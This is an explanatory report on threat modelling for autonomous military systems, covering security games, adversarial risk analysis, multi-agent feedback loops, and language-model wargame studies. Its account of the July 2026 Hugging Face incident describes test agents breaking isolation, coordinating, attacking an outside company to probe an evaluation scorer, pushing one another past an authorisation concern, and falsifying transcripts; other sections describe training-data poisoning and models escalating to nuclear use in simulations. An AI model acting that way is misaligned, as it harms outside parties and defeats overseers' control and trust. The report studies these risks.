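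Pita and colleagues built this idea into ARMOR, a program that has scheduled road checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007 and dog patrols since November 2007. Police specified the types of attacker, the damage each could do at each target and the volume of traffic, which affects the chance of catching anyone. ARMOR calculated how often each combination of checkpoints should appear, then drew the schedule at random with those odds. Officers could override the schedule, and ARMOR warned them if their changes made it less random. Before ARMOR, officers had alternated checkpoints, a pattern an observer could learn in a few days.

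ARMOR had to handle four attacker types, and the police had 784 possible actions for the dog patrols. Finding the best strategy against several types is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as such problems grow. ARMOR's solver took less than 80 seconds for all four types, while an older exact method could not solve the problem for more than two types within 20 minutes.

It is harder to say whether ARMOR stopped any attacks. In its designers' calculations, three dog units on its schedule scored better than six placed uniformly at random, but the score comes from the same payoffs that the program optimises. Checkpoints it scheduled led to several arrests, mostly over weapons in cars, but Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), a later review of the same research programme, evaluation was especially difficult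 because attacks were rare. The police kept using ARMOR for ten years, which is decent evidence that it was useful to them.

A fleet of autonomous vessels suits this kind of model in one respect: its software is a commitment. If B steals a copy, B is in the position of the follower that has watched the patrols for months. A's best protection is for the software to choose routes at random, so that the copy shows B only the odds. (A would also have to keep the random draws themselves secret.)

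Other assumptions fit the strait less well. The leader may not know whether the follower can observe its strategy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that in a broad class of security games, the leader's best commitment is also a good strategy against a follower that cannot see it. But the result fails when the attacker can hit several targets, as a navy can. The standard model also has only one attacker at a time. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) allows several, each with its own type and intensity of attack, and lets these depend on one another. A needs a model with this dependence because B is more likely to move on the islet while C is causing trouble.

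### Taking one side's view

The analyst can also advise one party instead of solving the game for everyone. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) does this by combining game theory with statistical risk analysis, using only that party's beliefs. Ordinary risk analysis also advises one party based on its own beliefs, but it treats an attack much like a storm. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) points out that it cannot represent an intelligent opponent's strategic thinking.

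In adversarial risk analysis, A chooses the defence d that maximises

Σₐ u(d, a) × π(a | d),

where u(d, a) is A's payoff if the adversary takes action a, and π(a | d) is A's probability that it will do so after seeing d. Most of the work goes into π. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, explain how to get it by simulation. The analyst writes down distributions for what the adversary might value and believe. A computer draws one set of values and beliefs, finds the action that would be best for an adversary with that set, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which action a comes out best is π(a | d).

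Banks and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is about outcomes once everyone has acted, such as whether a missile hits. Epistemic uncertainty is about the adversary's values, beliefs and resources. Concept uncertainty is about how the adversary makes decisions. An analyst might assign a one-third probability each to an opponent that works out an equilibrium, one that doesn't think strategically, and one that thinks one step ahead. For A, concept uncertainty includes whether one of B's commanders or B's software is deciding.

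Banks and colleagues show that this method and Harsanyi's give the same answer when the adversary moves second and sees the defence. In that case, this method supplies the types and probabilities that Harsanyi's theory takes as given. When both sides move at once, the answers can differ and the regress comes back, because A has to model how B models A. The practical advice is to stop at the level where the analyst has no more information and use a deliberately vague distribution for the rest.

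Most published applications are in security and defence, including a shipowner facing pirates and protection against drones. In *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026), a convoy crosses a city during an insurgency without knowing what kind of opponent it faces. A designed experiment showed a clear advantage for a traveller that used the method, though only inside a model. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) describes its approach as more demanding than standard ones. The calculation grows quickly with several adversaries, and Banks and colleagues suggest keeping it manageable by assuming that the adversaries act independently. That assumption would be dangerous in the strait, where an opportunist may attack because a provoker has succeeded.

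### The opportunist's threshold

None of the types in A's loss table is an opportunist, and a fixed probability would represent one badly. Suppose that a successful attack would gain the opportunist G, a failed one would cost it L, and doing nothing is worth zero. If its chance of success is q, attacking pays when qG − (1 − q)L is above zero, which means when

q > L / (G + L).

With invented values of 50 for the gain from success and 100 for the loss from failure, attacking is worthwhile for the opportunist only if its chance of success exceeds 100/150, or two-thirds. On a normal day the chance is 0.5, so the opportunist does not attack. Then A's satellite link fails, its vessels lose contact with headquarters, and the chance rises to 0.7. Attacking is now worthwhile, although the opportunist's goals have not changed.

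An analyst who relied on the record of past behaviour would miss this. Banks and colleagues give one formula for learning from that record. It estimates the chance of an action by adding the number of times the adversary has taken it to a starting weight, then dividing by the total for all actions. With starting weights of one for attack and one for quiet, ten quiet years give a 1/12 chance of attack next year, or about 8%. The formula would suit an adversary whose circumstances never change, but it gives the same 8% whether or not the link is down.

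Adversarial risk analysis can handle the threshold if π depends on A's condition as well as its defence. Suppose A's analyst is unsure of the opportunist's gain and thinks any value from 20 to 120 equally likely. With a 0.5 chance of success, only gains above 100 justify an attack, so she puts the probability of an attack at 20%. When the outage raises the chance of success to 0.7, any gain above about 43 is enough, and the probability of an attack rises to 77%, even though her beliefs about the opportunist's gain have not changed.

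A can also use the formula to find ways to deter an attack. With the gain back at 50, raising the cost of failure from 100 to 150 lifts the threshold to 75%, above the chance of success during the outage. A backup link that kept that chance at 60% would also work. If the cost of failure stays at 100 but the adversary expects to lose 20 by doing nothing, the threshold falls to 80/150, or 53%.

A real opportunist has to guess its own chance of success. *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025) argues that attackers on computer networks usually face ambiguity, where the probabilities are unknown or unreliable, and that this involves different psychology from betting at known odds. A navy planning a raid on autonomous vessels probably faces ambiguity too, since it has few earlier raids to learn from. Its decision therefore depends on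 the chance of success it believes it has. A can deter the raid by concealing an outage, but it can also tempt the navy to attack by looking weaker than it is.

### Attackers that make mistakes

So far every adversary has picked its best option without fail. Quantal response relaxes this. An option with a higher expected payoff is more likely to be the one chosen, but worse options keep some probability. In the usual logit form, the chance of choosing option j is

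P(j) = exp(λUⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ),

where Uⱼ is the option's expected payoff and λ measures how sensitive the chooser is to differences between payoffs. If λ is zero the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches the best reply. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied the formula to all players at once and fitted it to laboratory data.

The opportunist's expected payoff from attacking is −25 on a normal day and +5 during the outage. With λ = 0.1, the chance of attack is about 8% on the normal day and 62% during the outage. The chance now rises gradually with the expected payoff instead of jumping at a threshold, so A faces some risk even when that payoff is negative. That seems right for a decision by a committee that might misjudge the odds.

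Small errors matter most where a defence relies on how the attacker breaks a tie. In Pita and colleagues' example, the leader can do better than a coin toss by playing top two-thirds of the time. The follower then gets the same payoff from left and right. The usual definition of the Stackelberg solution assumes that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour, here by choosing right, which gives the leader an average of 3.67. If the follower splits evenly between the two, the leader averages 2.67, which is worse than the coin toss.

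Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, found the same weakness in simulations of decoys on computer networks, where ties were common because duplicate servers are equally attractive targets. They compared a defence designed for a perfect attacker with one designed for an error-prone attacker, and varied both the attacker's true λ and the λ that the defender assumed. The defence designed for an error-prone attacker did better in all 144 comparisons, including those where the assumed λ was far from the true one. It also did well against several attackers whose errors followed a different pattern, but slightly worse than the other defence against those that nearly always picked the single best target.

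The size of the benefit is less clear than its direction. The abstract reports gains of 46% to 175%, but these come from a separate set of 25 game settings. In the main 16-machine game, the advantage never exceeded half a point on a loss of about 77. In a smaller network, a moderately irrational attacker, with λ near 0.5, did more damage than a perfectly rational one, so planning for a perfectly rational enemy is not always the cautious choice.

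*Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes experiments with human attackers in which defenders did better when they modelled the attackers as imperfectly rational, whether the attackers were novices or security experts. The method needs a value for λ, though, and there is little data on navies under fire from which to estimate it. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) notes that psychologists have several rival models of how people depart from rationality and do not agree on which fits best.

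A deeper problem is that, without further assumptions about the errors, quantal response can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game of this kind, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. A good fit to past incidents therefore does not prove that the model is right. The logit form with one fixed λ does rule out some patterns, but only because the analyst has assumed a particular distribution of errors, which machines' errors may not follow. If every B vessel runs the same software, the whole fleet may make the same mistake in the same situation, and it could be one that no human captain would make.

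### Are the probabilities made up?

The 0.2 chance of a provoker in A's loss table is a guess, because A has no large record of similar straits to estimate it from, as an insurer has of fires. Writing the guess as a number can make it look better supported than it is and end a debate that should continue. But A can't avoid guessing by leaving the number out, since whichever rule it programs into its vessels will still rest on an assumption about how likely a provoker is.

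One way to expose the guess is to calculate the break-even probability. In both sets of probabilities above, a security-seeker is twice as likely as a provoker. If that ratio is kept, automatic fire has the lower expected loss only when the probability of a seizer is above 51%. The officer then only has to judge whether a seizer is more likely than not, rather than defend an estimate of 0.4 or 0.7.

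Ranges help when even the ratio is in doubt. If everyone who isn't a seizer is a security-seeker, the break-even point is 43%, and if they are all provokers, it is 62%. Delay is therefore better below 43% and automatic fire above 62%, whatever anyone believes about C. The dispute about C affects the choice only between those figures. The losses are invented too, so they also need ranges. With the second set of probabilities, delay remains better as long as A loses at least 35 by using automatic fire against a provoker, less than half the 80 in the table.

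Some decisions are robust to changes in the assumed probabilities. When Pita and colleagues varied the probability of one of two attacker types from 0.1 to 0.9, the recommended checkpoint schedule barely changed, and only at the extremes. A's choice between two rules of fire is much more sensitive, but the analyst can learn this only by varying the probabilities.

Structured expert judgement improves the guesses. Several experts give their probabilities separately before they discuss them. In some versions, they also answer questions with known answers, so that the analyst can give more weight to experts whose confidence matches how often they are right. Banks and colleagues prefer asking experts about the parts of the adversary's problem to asking them directly for the chance of an attack. An expert on B's navy may have sound views on what B would gain from the islet and how a failed landing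 would hurt its government, but much weaker ones on whether B will attack in March.

A threat model can also treat the probabilities themselves as unknown. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) models players who are unsure of both the other players' types and how common each type is. The players revise their beliefs over repeated rounds and can be cautious about each kind of uncertainty separately. This reflects uncertainty about the probabilities that a single figure would hide. But the players need many rounds to learn from, and A wants to avoid repeated naval combat.

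None of these replies helps if the true aim is missing from the list. Under Bayes' rule, a type that starts at zero probability stays there whatever the evidence. The analyst should therefore reserve some probability, say 10%, for goals that nobody has listed. She can't fill in the losses for those goals, but she can work out how large they would have to be to change her choice of rule. If she scales the second set of probabilities down to make room, delay remains the better rule unless A's loss in the unlisted case is at least 81 higher under delay than under automatic fire, which is a larger gap than any in the table.

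The reserved type can also help the analyst detect behaviour she didn't plan for. Suppose B's vessels start circling an empty patch of sea, which has a 1% chance under each listed type. If the analyst gives it a 50% chance under the reserved type, that type's probability rises from 10% to 85%. The 50% is arbitrary, so she shouldn't treat the 85% as a measurement. She could still have A's vessels hold fire and call an officer whenever they meet behaviour that fits none of the listed types.

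## What can go wrong when systems run by different parties meet?

Every adversary in A's loss table acts deliberately, but A could also suffer losses that nobody intended. Its vessels could end up in a battle that neither A nor B wanted, or an ally's software could shoot down one of its aircraft. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. It also argues that making each system faithful to its own operator will not prevent conflict between operators whose interests diverge.

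### Rivals that react to each other

Suppose one of B's boats turns towards the disputed islet to avoid a fishing vessel. A's software registers this as an approach and sends two boats to block it. B's software registers that A now has more boats near the islet and sends three. A's software responds to those, and so on. Each response follows its operator's rule, so an inspector who read either fleet's log would find no fault.

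A small model shows when this stops by itself. Each side keeps two boats near the islet and adds some for every boat the other side has there. If x is the number of A's boats and y the number of B's, then

x = 2 + ay and y = 2 + bx,

where a and b measure how strongly each side reacts. If ab is below 1, the numbers settle, with A's at 2(1 + a)/(1 − ab). If ab is 1 or more, they grow until somebody runs out of boats. With a = 0.8 for A, the results are:

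| B's reaction (b) | ab | Where the numbers settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, the same as A's | 0.64 | 10 boats each |
| 1.1 | 0.88 | 30 for A, 35 for B |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | They don't |

In the last case, if each side starts with two boats, A needs more than 60 after eight exchanges. Stability depends on both rules, and A doesn't know B's. If A's engineers tested their software against a copy of itself, each side would settle at ten boats, and the engineers could wrongly conclude that the software was safe. A could make the loop stable by cutting its reaction to 0.6, but it would then have 32 boats to B's 50.

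Whether anyone can step in depends on how quickly the systems respond to each other. If each exchange takes a day, the admirals have a week to notice what is happening and call each other, but they have only 80 minutes if each exchange takes ten minutes.

The best-documented case of such a loop comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. The two federal market regulators investigated jointly and found that a large fund had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch,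 these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Other buyers withdrew and the price fell sharply. Then the exchange's safety mechanism stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

Hammond and colleagues cite a study of the crash by Kirilenko and others as part of their evidence that errors tolerable in one system can compound across many. The causes of the crash are still disputed. The exchange that handled the contracts denied that the fund's selling was to blame, and in 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to charges that included placing orders he meant to cancel. The crash may therefore have involved some deception as well as feedback.

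The strait differs from the market in several ways, most of which make the strait look more dangerous. A single exchange could halt every trader in the contract at once, but no authority can halt both fleets. Exchanges cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades afterwards, but a sinking can't be reversed. Low prices attract buyers, which helps a market correct itself, whereas a gathering fleet attracts another fleet. Regulators could read a record of every trade, while A and B would keep their logs secret. The strait is safer in one respect, because boats are slow. A loop between vessels would take minutes or hours, which gives an officer time to intervene if someone alerts him. Loops between jammers or between cyber weapons could run much faster.

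### Allies that misidentify each other

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. A US Army Patriot missile battery shot down the second, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. A British board of inquiry reconstructed how this happened.

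1. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers coded radio queries from friendly forces, had failed. The inquiry suspected a power failure, but as FlightGlobal (2004) reported, the equipment seemed normal to the crew.
2. Parts of the battery's communications system were still on their way to the Gulf, so the battery was working in what FlightGlobal calls autonomous mode. Here that meant working without its usual links to other units. People still made the decision to fire.
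3. The Patriot computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other signs, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado matched them as it began its descent.
4. The battery's rules allowed it to fire in self-defence. Its newly trained crew had about a minute to decide, and its training had taught it to react quickly and trust the system, conditions that favour automation bias.

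In a written statement to Parliament, the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) said that no single cause was to blame for the accident. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists the inquiry's eight contributory factors. Five concern the Patriot battery and one the Tornado's IFF equipment. The other two are aircraft routing and the orders and instructions, which should have kept the Tornado and the battery apart.

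Invented figures show why the broad criteria mattered. Suppose that 1,000 friendly aircraft approach the base for every enemy missile, that one in 100 has a faulty IFF, and that one in 20 happens to descend like a missile. On average, half an aircraft meets both conditions for each missile. If the computer recognises 95% of missiles, about a third of its alarms are friendly aircraft (0.5 out of 1.45). If tighter criteria for the descent matched only one aircraft in 200, that share would fall to about 5%, even if the computer recognised no more missiles. A crew that knows only that the computer recognises 95% of missiles could badly overestimate the chance that an alarm is a real missile.

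The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, reports a second, similar incident with coalition air defences within months, although the Ministry called the circumstances unique. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* records that the investigation took 12 months, partly because Britain had difficulty getting American technical data in a format its own systems could use. Britain and the United States were close allies with good reason to find the answer. A and B would have to work out what happened in the strait with much less help from each other.

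For A's threat model, the weak point is how a system interprets a missing message. The Patriot's software counted a missing reply as evidence of an enemy, although a broken transponder also gives no reply. If A links its vessels to an ally's, the analyst should list every message whose absence triggers an action, and what else could cause that absence.

### Outsiders that feed a system false information

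State C could cause such an error on purpose. It could deceive a military AI system in three broad ways, which require different kinds of access.

| Method | What C needs | Would a person who checked the data notice? |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor data, such as a ship that isn't there | A way to transmit signals or place decoys nearby | Often not, because the person sees the same false picture |
| Poisoned training data, which teaches the system a hidden error | Access to the data or a supplier, perhaps years earlier | Probably not until the error appears in use |
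| Altered inputs, such as markings that make a model misclassify a boat | Control over how the boat looks to the sensor | Often yes, because the boat may still look like a boat |

Ship-tracking data already contains false positions. In June 2021, public tracking data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both in port in Odesa. Days later, Russian forces did confront the British ship off Crimea. Software that had accepted the earlier tracks would have entered that encounter with a false record of British provocation.

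Deception is more dangerous when rivals already react to each other. In the earlier case, the fleets settle at 30 boats for A and 35 for B. If C adds three phantom B boats to A's picture, A sends more boats, B responds, and the fleets settle at 50 and 57, an increase of 42 real boats. If A finds the phantoms and removes them, the numbers fall back, provided nobody has fired. But by the time A starts to check, most of the boats it sees near the islet are real.

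False sensor data suits an actor that wants to provoke a conflict, a hidden error suits one willing to wait for an opportunity, and disguised landing craft suit one that wants to seize territory.

The defences differ too. Comparing radar with cameras can expose a false radio signal but will not remove an error introduced in training. Records of where training data came from help against poisoning but not against decoys. Having an officer look at the original image helps against altered inputs, but it takes up the time that automation was supposed to save.

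### Behaviour that no party chose

A system can also cause harm without a feedback loop, a confused ally or a deceiver. To describe these cases, an analyst has to separate what the operator intended, the objective the system received, and what the system did. The table separates the three for an invented patrol vessel and for a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

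| | A's patrol vessel | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Keep B's navy away without a fight | Measure the models' hacking ability inside a closed test |
| Objective | Minimise the hours B's boats spend near the islet | Obtain a hidden piece of data by exploiting a given flaw in a program |
| Behaviour | Blocks B's fishing harbour | Agents attacked another company for information about the test's scoring |

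The vessel did what its objective rewarded, so A's mistake was to leave the words "without a fight" out of the objective. The Hugging Face case is harder to explain. Two accounts of it, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, appeared on 26 August 2026. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on its investigation.

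OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. According to METR, about 1,200 of them still found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

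METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly intended to reveal how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI puts more weight on cheating by looking up solutions, though it also describes the agents as preoccupied with the scorer. Both accounts say that agents had already worked out the hidden data they needed but assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

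This adds another gap to the table, between the objective and how the system represents it. An analyst who read OpenAI's scoring code would have seen no reason for anyone to attack Hugging Face. Similarly, B could steal the exact objective of A's vessels and still fail to predict what they will do.

The agents also influenced each other. OpenAI describes one that stopped because the action it was considering seemed unauthorised. Another agent then posted an instruction to proceed, with a six-minute deadline, although nobody at OpenAI had given either agent authority over the other.

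METR's reading of the motive deserves some caution. Its team spent six days on OpenAI's premises. It had about 1,300 long transcripts, so it relied heavily on AI agents it calls "often-unreliable" to analyse them. OpenAI could redact material, but METR states that it lost nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Still, the team could read those agents' recorded reasoning, which is far more access than a rival government would get.

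The incident involved civilian models in a hacking test, which ran with reduced safeguards and controlled no weapons. It can't be used to estimate how often a patrol vessel would exceed its orders, because tens of thousands of agents took part in the test and a vessel that can only steer and shoot has fewer ways to act unexpectedly. The incident does prove that software can carry out a long, coordinated attack on an outside party without any human ordering it. The inference to military systems is strongest for cyber units, whose agents would have similar skills and tasks. The incident is also a reason to distrust any assurance that a system is harmless because it is isolated, since OpenAI believed its agents were isolated.

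### Telling an accident from an attack

Suppose B's port authority traces an intruder in its network to A's military software, and B wants to know whether A ordered the intrusion. Investigators might look for persistence, division of labour and attempts to hide the evidence, which usually suggest a human organisation with a plan. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident showed all three, so these signs no longer distinguish an ordered intrusion from an accidental one very reliably.

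B may learn more from what the intruder targets. A spy has little use for the scoring rules of a software test, so an intruder that searches for them and ignores shipping schedules is probably not collecting intelligence for A. But to recognise this pattern, B would need to know what A's software had been working on.

If B asked A whether A was responsible, a denial would prove little, even if B trusted the person who gave it, because A might not yet know. In the Hugging Face incident, an internal team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp its significance. The larger intrusion began around 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July. The company made the connection the next day and announced its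 involvement on 21 July. If Hugging Face had asked on 17 July, OpenAI could have denied responsibility in good faith and been wrong.

A confession backed by logs would be better evidence. Suppose B starts with a 20% belief that the intrusion was an accident. It thinks the probability that A would confess and hand over its logs within a week is 0.3 after an accident and 0.02 after a deliberate attack. If A does so, B's belief in an accident rises to 79%. If A stays silent, it falls only to 15%, because embarrassed governments often keep quiet. But if confessing works as an excuse, attackers will make false confessions. If they learned to supply convincing false logs and the 0.02 rose to 0.2, the same confession would leave B only 27% sure of an accident.

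B could check the logs only with extraordinary access. The Decoder reports that METR thinks outside investigators need to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data. A's navy seems very unlikely to allow B's navy this access, so B will usually have to decide without being able to check them.

### What a hotline can do

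The United States and China have started to build a channel for such moments. The White House announced the incident channel on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, along with a regular dialogue on AI, which it calls "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) shows that China's State Council confirmed both in nearly the same words but kept the term AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it is also unclear what notice each side would give the other.

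The hotline between Washington and Moscow suggests what the channel could achieve. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy took nearly twelve hours to arrive and be decoded. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following year and used it in the wars of 1967, 1971 and 1973. China-US Focus argues that the link more than once gave leaders a few hours before they did something irreversible, though it settled no major dispute. Over an AI channel, the sender could likewise report that a system has malfunctioned, explain what it is doing to stop that system, and say which systems to disconnect.

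It can do so only if the sender knows about the malfunction and the other side answers. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a poor record. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the US bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after US and Chinese aircraft collided in 2001. The separate defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call. Before the September announcement, Karson and Koh proposed a voluntary channel for technical facts. It would exclude questions of blame, and clearly hostile acts by states would be handled elsewhere. These limits make sense for keeping the line open, but they leave out the question B most wants answered.

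They would also place the channel in civilian agencies, because political quarrels tend to disrupt military channels. A separate proposal, IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, includes both military and civilian subgroups and would adapt existing defence channels for military AI. Under the civilian design, officials would know where to report a runaway commercial agent but might not know where to report a patrol vessel that fired by mistake.

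Later talks between the US and China dealt more directly with weapons. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models, and he again described a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites an account by the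 Chinese news agency Xinhua in which Xi called for AI to stay under human control, which is less specific than the agreement Bessent described.

Bessent's version covers only "major" operations, so most of what could go wrong in the strait could happen even if both governments keep to it. After a human approves a patrol, the vessels can exchange fire without anyone having launched a major operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Without them, negotiators will struggle to say which decisions need a person or which malfunctions warrant a telephone call.

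## Do language models escalate in simulated crises?

In most published tests, language models that play national leaders tend to use more force as a game goes on. In the most widely reported recent study, they threatened or used nuclear weapons in almost every game, though accounts disagree about what the study's best-known figure, 95%, refers to. How far the models escalate depends on the model and the situation. This matters to A's analyst because, if B's admiral consults a language model in a crisis, the model's tendencies become part of the threat.

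### How a model plays a wargame

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people or models make the decisions. When a language model plays, the game consists entirely of text. A researcher writes a prompt describing the state the model leads, that state's forces and aims, the crisis it faces, and the available actions. The model writes out some reasoning and chooses from those actions, software works out the consequences, and the result goes into the prompt for the next turn. The model has access only to the history included in the prompt, so the designer decides how much of the past each side can take into account.

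A simulated crisis also needs a way to decide what each action leads to. When people play, a control team usually does this. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) used fixed rules and another model instead. Each action changed figures such as a nation's GDP and military capacity by set amounts, while GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, summarised how relations between the nations had changed. These summaries could have contributed to escalation, because if GPT-3.5 wrote that a naval exercise had alarmed the neighbours, the models playing those neighbours would receive this before their next move.

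Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions by severity and calculated an escalation score from what each nation did. Such a score depends on its weights. For example, if a protest counted for 1 point and a missile strike for 20, a nation that protested 30 times would score 30 and look more dangerous than one that launched a single missile strike, which would score 20. Reporting only the most severe act would reverse the order, but one missile strike would then look the same as ten, so it is safer to report both the total and the most severe act.

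### Kahn's ladder

The usual way to rank the actions comes from Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist. His 1965 escalation ladder listed 44 rungs, or possible acts in a crisis, from mild to extreme. Kahn argued that a conflict can grow by degrees and that some steps matter more than others. A firebreak is a gap between rungs that both sides recognise and at which they may stop. The best-known firebreak separates conventional weapons from nuclear ones.

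Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, adapted the ladder for language models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, offers them 30 options, including these:

| Value | Option | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete Surrender | Withdraws unconditionally and pays reparations |
| −5 | Minimal Concession | Makes a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| 0 | Return to Start Line | Returns all forces to their positions before the crisis |
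| 80 | Major Conventional Operations | Launches a full-scale assault |
| 125 | Nuclear Signaling | Announces that it is considering nuclear weapons |
| 350 | Nuclear Threat | Targets the opponent's forces and demands withdrawal |
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | Hits a military target with a tactical weapon |
| 725 | Expanded Nuclear Campaign | Makes several tactical strikes and threatens strategic ones |
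| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | Targets major cities and demands surrender |
| 950 | Final Nuclear Warning | Prepares a strategic strike and offers a last chance |
| 1000 | Strategic Nuclear War | Attacks the capital and population centres |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on the battlefield, and strategic ones for use against the enemy's homeland. The models received only the names and descriptions, so they had to infer the order.

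Payne chose the values, and the gaps between rungs vary. All-out conventional war is at 100, only 25 points below a nuclear announcement, while a limited nuclear strike is 125 points below the next rung. An average over many moves can therefore show that a model became more aggressive, but a 50-point rise doesn't always represent the same amount of escalation. The ladder also mixes threats with acts, and ranks threatening a city (850) above making several tactical strikes (725).

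A and B might also disagree about how to order an escalation ladder for the strait. A may rank sinking an uncrewed boat below jamming a satellite because neither kills anyone and the boat is cheaper. B may rank the sinking higher because it would be shown on television.

### The 2024 studies

Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base. In each run, a single model played all eight nations, which were simplified versions of real countries, named after colours. Some nations wanted to change the world order and others wanted to preserve it. The game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. Each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which included trade agreements, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The researchers told the models in the prompt that their actions would have real-world consequences, and did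 not mention a simulation.

The simulations started from an invasion, a cyberattack, or a neutral scenario with no initial conflict. All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even from the neutral start. They built up arms in response to one another, and their jumps to more severe actions were hard to predict. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some explained their choices by the need to deter an enemy or to strike first.

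The result from the neutral start is the most interesting, because there was no conflict for the models to join. However, each model interacted only with copies of itself, as A's software did in its engineers' test, so the result doesn't show how GPT-4 would react to Claude or a human. Rivera and colleagues kept GPT-4-Base's results separate because it lacked the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. They warn against treating any of the results as a forecast of how such systems would generally act.

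A study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, also from 2024, compared language models with national-security experts by putting both through the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, an essay critical of Payne's work, gives the number of experts as 214; the study's first preprint had 107. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. A model that treats every opponent alike can't help A's analyst tell a seizer from a security-seeker.

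### Payne's tournament

Payne wanted to see models with different habits play each other over many turns, and he used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states resembled the Cold War superpowers around 1960. State Alpha had more warheads and better technology, while State Beta had a much larger army and a leader who liked risk.

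A turn went as follows.

1. Reflection: each model assessed the crisis, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement.
2. Forecast: it predicted the opponent's next action and stated how confident it was.
3. Decision: it issued a public signal of what it intended and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal.
4. Outcome: the program revealed both actions at once and moved territory towards the side that had chosen the higher rung, by an amount that depended on the gap.
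5. Accident: if an action was on a nuclear rung, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would push it one to three rungs higher. Only the side that suffered the accident learned that it was one.

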